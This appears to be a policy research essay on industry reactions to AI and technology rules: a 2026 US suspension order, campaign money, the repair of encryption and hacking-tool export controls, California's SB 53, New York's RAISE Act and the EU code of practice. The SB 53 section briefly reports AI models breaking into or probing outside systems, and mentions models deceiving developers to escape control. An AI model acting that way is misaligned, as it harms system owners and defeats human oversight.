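Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days earlier, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, so the company held this position before the order and kept it afterward.

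When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A source told Axios that the government might not have needed export controls if such a scale had existed (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

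A company would not normally treat a regulator this way if it had written it off as incompetent, but Anthropic had commercial reasons to cooperate whatever it thought of the Commerce Department. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility from the government could have got in the way. Investors would also worry about a company if officials could switch off its best product.

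On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the company said that government review of access should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release in July.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's own plan for legislation, which would write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law, strengthen CAISI, and then stop states from making their own rules. That would give companies a single set of requirements, most of which they already had to meet in the largest states.

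Other executives held similar views. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report from late June in which executives at frontier companies said that the administration's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They now wanted a formal framework, although some of the industry had donated heavily to Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. Their complaint is plausible because Biden's order had asked for reports, while Trump's government could take a product off the market in an evening. However, executives may think better of Biden's rules now that they no longer apply.

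Asking for regulation can also be self-serving. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that large companies like Facebook had the resources to follow more rules but small ones might struggle, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Companies with less to gain from regulation were happier with the status quo. At a technology festival in San Francisco in October 2026, AI founders and venture capitalists were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Few of them had models so powerful that officials would want them withdrawn.

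### Campaign money and the midterms

The industry's political spending shows the same split. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, along with others, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted one light national framework instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

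Most of this money was in place before the export order, so the order cannot explain it. SB 1047 might explain it, since Andreessen Horowitz had fought that bill. But when Leading the Future began, the bill had been dead for almost a year and other states were considering new bills, so the donors also had future costs to worry about. The day after Trump signed the June order, companies were already pressing Congress harder to override state laws, according to a news story republished by Senator Warren's office.

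The founders of Andreessen Horowitz had a grievance, but it had little to do with technical errors. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Masnick quotes a July 2024 podcast in which they explained why they were backing Trump. They complained that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the agency regulating cryptocurrency investments had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They had, however, met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. Their complaint resembles what Murphy found among Australian taxpayers, who resented unfair treatment more than error. But the firm also had very large investments in cryptocurrency and AI, and its founders were publicly justifying a political choice.

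Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that by October, AI executives were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the industry's spending will weaken later rules.

### What AI developers think of regulators

Campaign money reflects the views of a few rich people and companies. The engineers and researchers who build AI may think differently, but there is little good evidence about how much they trust regulators. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They put a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. The survey came before any of the rules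 discussed here, so it is at most a baseline. No published survey seems to have asked AI developers how much they trusted a regulator before and after one of its rules.

Employees have sometimes disagreed openly with their employers. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former staff of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. The signatories were self-selected and a tiny share of the workforce, but they knew the technology well and had read the bill, which their companies called unworkable.

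### What the responses suggest about distrust

| Question | Compute thresholds | SB 1047 | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did opposition begin before the rule? | Yes, in Europe | Yes, companies fought the drafts | Not at Anthropic, which had called for a power to block models |
| Did companies resist everything or only costly rules? | Most accepted the reporting duties | OpenAI opposed the bill but agreed to federal testing | Anthropic increased its cooperation with the Commerce Department |
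| Did resistance fall after a correction? | No clear test | At Anthropic, but not at Google, Meta or OpenAI | No clear test, as the error and the cost ended together |
| Did people with little to lose object? | Some researchers | Some academics, while some company staff supported it | Yes, mostly to secrecy and arbitrary power |

Within about a week in August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, test its models before release. A company that disliked all oversight would not have volunteered for the testing. However, the bill carried penalties and the agreement did not, so commercial interest would also explain OpenAI's choices. The bill and the agreement also involved different governments, so this case is a poor test of whether distrust of one agency spreads to everything that agency does.

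Anthropic is a better test because it received an order it believed was technically wrong. It kept working with the department that issued the order and asked for stronger law. It wanted changes to the process, including published standards, equal treatment of competitors and decisions based on evidence. The Politico report suggests that executives elsewhere reached much the same view after watching these events.

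Frontier developers mostly responded to the disputed order of June 2026 by calling for better rules. Investors and founders were the most hostile to regulation in general, but many of them had opposed it before the order and were not its targets. This is evidence against the claim that technical errors turn an industry against oversight, though six months is too short to rule out a lasting effect.

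Companies also find it easy to ask for better rules before anyone has written them. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The executives who wanted a formal framework in June 2026 have yet to show that they would accept one with penalties, independent testing and a real power to stop a release.

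## How export controls on encryption and hacking tools were repaired

Software companies have lived under corrected export controls for decades, while executives who ask for better AI rules have yet to live under any. American officials replaced threats against academic cryptographers with a voluntary review of papers, rewrote the encryption export rules in 2000, and worked from 2015 to 2022 to fix a control on hacking tools. Most people who had fought the original restrictions tolerated the corrected ones. But each correction also made the restriction less demanding, so it is hard to tell whether opponents tolerated the new rules because the flaws were fixed or because the rules required less of them.

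### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that he gave only his home address and that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have the support of the universities' lawyers.

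The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not justify the order or tell him how to appeal, and withdrew it within months after protests. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, that publishing the results of two proposed projects would probably harm national security. The foundation funded both, but asked one of the researchers, Leonard Adleman, to hold back for up to 60 days any result that might need classifying, while officials looked at it.

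The weakness in these rules was legal rather than technical, since the NSA understood cryptography very well. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a 1978 Justice Department memorandum, which concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas. The episode is therefore better evidence on whether a fairer procedure can overcome distrust of an agency's motives than on whether correcting a technical error can.

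In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of nine to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They proposed a trial of the following system instead:

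1. The NSA invites authors to send it their papers when they send them to a journal.
2. It returns each paper promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
4. The author and the journal may ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in a real system, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

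Authors had submitted 25 papers by March 1982 and about 46 by the time Wallerstein wrote later that year. The NSA raised concerns about two of them and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

Pierce nonetheless calls the scheme a failure, and quotes a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The count of 46 papers makes that doubtful, because the field published fewer than 100 a year. But MIT already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography papers, so the total may overstate how many researchers the scheme persuaded. Pierce also mentions a scientist who turned down a National Science Foundation grant for fear that the NSA would control his work. This is one of the few cases in the encryption dispute of someone giving up money out of distrust.

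The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might reach print before anyone could object, because journals received papers at the same time as the agency did. The scheme suited an unusually small field, with a few dozen researchers, hardly any dangerous papers, and an agency that could understand all of them. Wallerstein did not think other sciences met these conditions.

### The encryption rule of January 2000

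The export rules of the 1990s limited the length of encryption keys and made companies apply for permission for each customer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers almost anywhere. Officials reviewed each product once, and the company could normally start exporting it after 30 days. Foreign governments could buy retail products on the same terms, but specialised products often required a licence. Programmers could post open-source encryption online for anyone to download, as long as they e-mailed the government the internet address.

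This corrected the main technical errors. Officials no longer expected a programmer to keep foreigners away from a website, and a company selling through resellers no longer had to name every final customer. The 30-day wait also gave companies a date to plan around, whereas Philip Karn had waited 119 days for an answer to his first appeal.

Companies still wanted looser rules. A lawyer was soon gathering comments from the industry to send to the government, according to FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* (2000). The Bureau of Export Administration listed 19 commenters, including IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Hewlett-Packard. In October 2000 the Bureau removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped treating those countries' governments differently from other customers.

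Later changes mostly reduced paperwork. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the office was by then called, ended the wait and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products. Companies could instead classify these products themselves and report them once a year. In March 2021 the bureau dropped that annual report for most mass-market products, meaning those sold to the general public, and the e-mail notice for most open-source code. The law firm Goodwin called the changes "well-received" in *Spring Cleaning* (2021).

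Some duties remained after these changes and a further amendment in 2022:

| Product | What the company or programmer must do |
|---|---|
| Most mass-market products, such as a messaging app | Check that the product qualifies; no report |
| Some components of mass-market products, and their software | Classify them and list them in an annual report |
| Open-source code using standard cryptography | Nothing |
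| Open-source code using non-standard cryptography | E-mail the government |
| Most cryptographic libraries sold separately | Ask officials to classify the product, and usually wait 30 days |
| Tools for breaking codes or penetrating networks | As the rules for that tool require, and get a licence if the customer plans to break into other people's systems |

The law firm Thompson Hine notes the exception for non-standard cryptography. According to Arnold & Porter (2021), most libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use, gained nothing in 2021 because a product whose main function is information security does not count as mass-market.

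The history suggests that firms accept the rule more because it requires so little of them than because it is well designed. The January 2000 rule had already removed the worst errors, yet companies kept asking for relief, and over the next two decades they mainly obtained less waiting and less reporting. A company that makes a messaging app now has hardly anything left to resist. The makers of separate libraries would be a better test, since they carry most of the remaining burden. If they object no more than app makers do, the rule's design probably explains some of the acceptance.

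The lack of a public campaign against the encryption review requirement on the scale of the 1990s is some evidence against lasting distrust. Companies that wanted a review had to send technical information about their products to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Their compliance is weak evidence of what they thought of the agency, because the law required it. But a company convinced that the NSA was acting in bad faith had good reason to fight the requirement.

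### A definition that caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of goods whose export each member will control under its own laws. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In December 2013, Britain and France persuaded the rest of the 41 members to add such tools to the lists (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

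The members had to describe spyware in words, and they tried to do so by how it works. Under their definition, software was "intrusion software" if it met both of these conditions:

- It avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a device's protections.
- It extracts or changes data, or modifies "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

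An execution path is the order in which a computer carries out a program's instructions. Attackers often break in by diverting a program from its usual path to instructions they supplied.

But defenders routinely do the same thing. A security patch diverts a faulty program to corrected instructions. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's path so that engineers can patch, monitor or debug it. An early firewall for Windows installed itself by a similar method. The condition about defeating protections did not help much, because criminals use protections too. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, may shield itself from removal, and whoever cleans the computer has to get past that shield.

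In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) identifies a deeper problem: nothing in a program's code marks one path as standard. A path is standard only if the programmers intended it, and no general method can recover their intentions from the code. The definition was supposed to avoid judging anyone's intent, but it depended on the programmers' intent. The control threatened Bratus's own work as a security researcher, but anyone can check the argument against the definition.

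The drafters had seen part of the danger. They exempted debuggers and a few other tools. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but left the software itself uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code. However, the control still covered tools that find flaws automatically and then generate code to exploit them. Researchers exchange these tools too, and use them to prove that a flaw is real and to work out which flaws to fix first.

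The control was technically naive, judged by its drafters' purpose. They wanted to stop spyware from reaching dictators, but their rule also covered much of the work of protecting people from spyware. Microsoft partly blamed secrecy. Wassenaar members keep most of their negotiations confidential, so security experts outside government had little chance to discuss the text before members adopted it.

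### What the comments of 2015 changed

The European Union soon adopted the control. The United States first published a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which was harsher in some respects than the international text. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The bureau admitted that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS" and gave the public two months to comment.

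It received almost 300 comments, most of which made one or more of three complaints:

- The control was too broad and described the intended products incorrectly.
- It would require licences for a great deal of legitimate security work.
- Its restrictions on know-how could cripple research.

In Google's comment, Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist there, expected the company to need thousands of licences, and maybe tens of thousands, because the control could cover e-mails, entries in bug-tracking systems and even conversations between engineers in different countries. The bureau estimated that the paperwork for one application would take 58 minutes, so ten thousand applications would take about 9,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly five people. Google was guessing and had an interest in guessing high, but even a tenth as many applications would have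 slowed the repair of dangerous flaws.

Commercial interest cannot explain all the opposition, because some critics had no products to sell. Academics objected, as did EFF, which thought the American draft went much further than the equivalent British rules. Privacy International, a campaign group that shared the rule's aim and had pressed Britain to restrict spyware exports, conceded in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked strong and clear protection for research.

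The bureau could have added exceptions to its draft, but they would not have fixed the faulty definition in the international text. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States had proposed removing some of the controls. That December, the other members refused to narrow the text.

From June 2016, the American delegation included two outside experts on security flaws, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland. Moussouris explains in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that they helped clarify the wording so that it would not disrupt internet defences. She thought paperwork under the old text could have caused days or weeks of delay in responding to an attack such as WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide in 2017.

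In December 2017 the members agreed on three changes:

- The control on products now covered those for the "command and control" of intrusion software, meaning the system through which an operator directs it. The earlier wording had covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The control on know-how no longer applied when people shared it to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack.
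- Software that only delivered updates authorised by a system's owner was exempt.

CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the changes. Hinck was more cautious, because the definition of intrusion software stayed the same and might still cover legitimate products not used to report flaws or respond to attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) still saw many difficult problems in defining such software.

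The industry softened its opposition before the text improved, much as OSHA's critics did when the agency promised reform in 1977. In April 2017, eight months before the reopened negotiations produced a result, BSA, a trade association for software companies, applauded the government for reopening them (BSA, 2017).

### How the 2021 rule works

Almost four years after the renegotiation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) finally applied the control in the United States. A company works through it as follows:

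1. It checks whether the product is covered. The rule applies to tools for creating, directing or delivering intrusion software, to the know-how behind them, and to some equipment for monitoring internet traffic. It leaves out software that anyone can already download.
2. If the product is a tool for intrusion software, the company starts from the assumption that it needs a licence for every country except Canada.
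3. It then looks at an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which removes the need for a licence for most customers. ACE excludes a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and most government customers in a longer list of countries. It also excludes private customers in some countries, including China and Russia, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or American subsidiaries, or need the product to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.
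4. Whoever the customer is, ACE does not apply if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without permission from the system's owner or operator.

Some examples show how this works in practice:

| What an American company wants to export | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A tool covered by the rule, to a Brazilian firm that will test its own network | No |
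| The same tool, to a private software firm in China for the same purpose | Yes |
| The same tool, to a privately owned bank in China for the same purpose | No |
| Technical details of a flaw, to the Chinese firm that has to fix it | No |
| Spyware, to Brazilian police who will put it on suspects' phones | Yes |

The last example matters most because spyware is made to read a device without its owner's permission. A company that sells it for its usual purpose therefore cannot use ACE in any country. The definition is as broad as before, but whether an export qualifies for ACE now depends heavily on permission. Bratus and colleagues had suggested a similar test in 2014. They wanted to control software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission, and to keep break-in techniques out of the definition.

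The bureau received only 12 comments this time, according to the Federal Register (2022). It postponed the start of the rule from January to March 2022, and in May it clarified who counted as a government customer and simplified a section that people had found confusing. It refused two other requests:

- One company said that it would have to check whether every foreign researcher it dealt with was acting for a government, and that this would discourage cooperation. The bureau agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because otherwise governments could get the tools through intermediaries.
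- Others wanted the exemption for reporting flaws to cover research that prevents attacks in general. The bureau thought that the rule did not restrict most of this work anyway, and promised guidance instead of an amendment.

The first of these disputes was about how much inconvenience security is worth, and better technical knowledge would not have settled it.

The strongest remaining complaint is about complexity. Steptoe (2021), a law firm that advises exporters, pointed out that companies have to analyse the rule and keep records even when it restricts nothing they do, and that the exemption for reporting flaws covers know-how but not hardware or software. The bureau estimated that the extra paperwork would cost $2,520 a year nationwide, based on 170 licence applications taking about half an hour each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody supplied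 a better figure. The commenter was surely right about the total cost, since the estimate covers the time spent filling in applications but not the lawyers who work out whether a company needs a licence.

The fall from almost 300 comments to 12 suggests that the resistance had mostly gone. Comment counts are a crude measure, since one letter may represent a thousand companies and people may have tired of the subject after six years. But the same bureau had run the encryption controls under its earlier name, and Bratus and colleagues had compared the new control to those of the 1990s. If old distrust had been driving the opposition, a corrected text from the same bureau should have reduced it less.

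### Design features of the repaired rules

| Feature | Review of papers | Encryption rule | Hacking-tool control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts check the rule before it binds | Yes, they helped design it | Partly, as formal comments came after it took effect | Yes, in 2015 and during the renegotiation |
| The rule depends on use or customer | No, it depended on the subject of the paper | Mostly on the customer and how the product was sold | Yes, on both |
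| Exemptions for defenders or researchers | Not needed, as nobody had to comply | Yes, for open-source code | Yes, for reporting flaws and responding to attacks |
| Published text | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the international talks were confidential |
| Deadlines or appeal | Prompt replies and an appeal committee | A 30-day wait | None of its own |
| Planned revision | It began as a trial | No fixed schedule, but frequent changes | Wassenaar members revise the lists every year |

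Only two features clearly appear in all three columns. Officials published the American text, and people outside government who understood the technology had a real chance to change it. Outside advice seems to have been most useful when it came early. The 2015 draft did little harm in the United States because it never took effect, while the encryption rules of the 1990s cost companies sales for years before officials corrected them.

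Defining a rule by use also makes it harder to enforce. A customer can lie about its plans, and a seller may prefer not to ask. An officer can measure the length of a key, but must investigate to decide whether a company had "reason to know" that its customer would spy on people. This kind of rule works best where sellers normally know their customers, as with companies that sell spyware to governments. It would work badly for free software such as PGP, whose author did not know who was using it.

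### Which changes improved the rules and which emptied them

A change to a rule is an improvement if it exempts people the drafters never meant to cover, and a concession if it exempts the people they meant to regulate.

By that test, the end of the 40-bit limit was a concession. The NSA had wanted foreigners to use encryption it could break, but after 2000 American companies could sell them products too strong for it to break. The government probably lost less than it seems, since foreign companies were already selling strong products, and it kept the technical reviews and some control over sales to foreign governments. The 30-day wait was an improvement because it made the process predictable and still gave officials time to examine a product. The government lost very little by ending the e-mail notices for ordinary open-source code, since they only gave the location of code that was already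 public.

The NSA also gave up compulsory review of papers, so a researcher who made a dangerous discovery could simply publish it. The agency probably could not have compelled review anyway, because the Justice Department had already advised that doing so under the arms rules was unconstitutional. The right of appeal improved the scheme without weakening it.

The changes to the hacking-tool control were mostly improvements. They exempted people who repair security flaws but still required a licence to sell spyware. The control is the best evidence that good design can reduce resistance, because companies accepted a rule that still covered its main target and took some effort to follow. That evidence is limited, because compliance took far less effort than Google had feared in 2015 and most security companies do not sell spyware.

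How much the control achieves is also uncertain. Hinck notes that revelations about European companies selling surveillance software to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the European Union adopted the control. A licence requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the licence and sellers obey. Companies may therefore accept even a well-aimed rule partly because officials rarely enforce it.

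The repair was also slow. The United States did not apply the control until March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to it. Its negotiators could try to correct the text at the annual Wassenaar meeting, but every change needed the consent of all the members, including Russia, and the first attempt failed.

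## Whether later AI laws corrected the first ones

California replaced its failed AI bill much faster than the Wassenaar members repaired their control on hacking tools. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Most large developers accepted the new law, but it requires much less of them, so their acceptance alone doesn't show that the state had corrected an error.

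### The working group's advice

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He asked three people to lead the work: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and finished in June.

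Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not support or oppose any bill. They argued that developers know the most about their models, so the state should make them publish what they know and let outsiders check it. Their advice included the following:

- Protect outside researchers who test models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such tests, and researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit.
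- Consider protecting whistleblowers even when nobody has broken the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be acting legally.
- Collect reports of incidents, starting with a narrow list of harms and revising it as reports come in.
- Choose thresholds that match the purpose of the rule, and make them easy to change.

On the last point, they suggested that a rule meant to spare start-ups could depend on revenue or staff numbers, and that a rule about hacking could depend on how well a model does in hacking tests. Officials should also be able to replace the measure itself, not only raise or lower the threshold.

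### What SB 53 dropped, kept and added

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish it and follow it |
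| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Reports on new models | Only to the state | Published with each release |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Part of the general duty of care | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office |
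| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 also dropped the proposed oversight board and the duties on companies that rent out computing power. It added a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and required a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

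Some of these changes corrected real weaknesses. Counting the computation used for fine-tuning partly closes a gap in the older thresholds, though the count still excludes computation during use, which can also improve a model's performance. A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has to work out what reasonable care means for copies it cannot control.

SB 53 did not correct the error that Newsom named in his veto of SB 1047, which was to focus on the largest models regardless of how people used them. The new law has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most duties. But its duties are lighter, mainly requiring companies to publish documents, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm. That is a fair reason for Newsom to accept a threshold he had rejected before.

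### Why companies accepted it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to him in August 2025, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After the bill became law, OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations had opposed it, mainly because they wanted a single national law.

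According to one reading, the later law won the companies over because it was better designed. Experts, led in part by a critic of SB 1047, advised the state in public, and the companies could comment before the legislature settled the text. The law largely required what the leading developers had already promised to do, so its drafters did not have to guess what was technically possible.

The companies may instead have accepted the law because it cost them little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main rules. The legislature also removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 shortly before passing it. Auditing is not technically naive, and the working group had recommended independent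 checks, so removing the requirement was a concession.

Unlike the first reading, the second explains why OpenAI and Meta changed their minds. By the time SB 1047 reached Newsom, its author had already fixed the worst technical problem, which concerned other people's copies of a model, and both companies still opposed it. They changed their minds after the state had removed liability, audits and the shutdown requirement. The argument's weakness is that SB 53 changed both the drafting process and the burden on companies. A law that the same experts helped write but that kept the audits would be a better test.

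### What is known about compliance

Developers published the required safety frameworks, and most did so by adapting documents they already had. Anthropic released its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect.

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The group said that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with that rating, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 mostly holds companies to rules they write themselves, so vague wording in those rules weakens the law.

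The incidents of 2026 exposed a larger gap. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems, including American and Australian government websites. The state laws would not clearly have required the companies to report these incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to escape control. A break-in that caused no such harm might therefore fall outside the law.

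This narrow definition follows the working group's advice to begin with a short list of harms. The advice was sensible, because many trivial reports would have been useless, but it works only if someone widens the list quickly. California can do that through the yearly review, which SB 1047's critics would probably have welcomed.

The public can't yet tell how well companies report incidents, because the reports are confidential and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. In September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that neither the public nor legislators had meaningful insight into whether companies were following their own commitments. The coalition wants a stricter law, so it has a motive to describe the present one as weak. But SB 53 had been in effect for nine months by then, and its main purpose was to provide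 that insight.

SB 53 won acceptance and constrains companies a little. It makes them write down what they will do and lets the attorney general sue if they plainly don't do it, but it doesn't let the state stop a dangerous release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York took a similar course with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no such ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. It is slightly stricter than California's law because it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates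 an office to oversee the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the softer law. Technical errors had little to do with their support, because a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases may be vague or costly without misjudging how AI works. Opposition continued after the law was softened, and Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign group, spent money against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

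### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but left the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is the simplest way to comply with the act, though not the only one. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and delivered the final text in July 2025, more than two months late. Model developers also met separately with the experts, and some campaign groups thought these meetings gave the developers too much influence.

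The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models and requires more than SB 53 does. A company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It usually has to let independent outsiders evaluate the model. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. However, each company sets its own risk limit, so a careless one could set it high.

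More than two dozen companies signed the code within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

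Kaplan objected to the code's legal scope, not to a misunderstanding of the technology. As with SB 1047, Meta also had more to lose than most companies, because it could not monitor what people did with copies of its open models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg later told President Trump privately that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A company that objects to regulators on both sides of the Atlantic probably has commercial reasons or dislikes regulation in general, rather than distrusting Brussels in particular.

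The code is some evidence that developers will accept rules with substance. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both welcomed SB 53, had signed the code, which is stricter, about two months before. But the AI Act already bound them whether or not they signed, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Without signing, they would have had to prove compliance another way, under closer scrutiny.

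The code also helps explain why SB 53 met so little resistance. A company that had written a safety framework for the EU could use much of it in California, so SB 53 cost less to comply with than it would have without the code. OpenAI's request that California accept the European code supports this explanation.

### The delayed parts of the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, but the European standards bodies fell far behind schedule. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products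 such as machinery. In the spring of 2026, Parliament and the member states both backed a delay.

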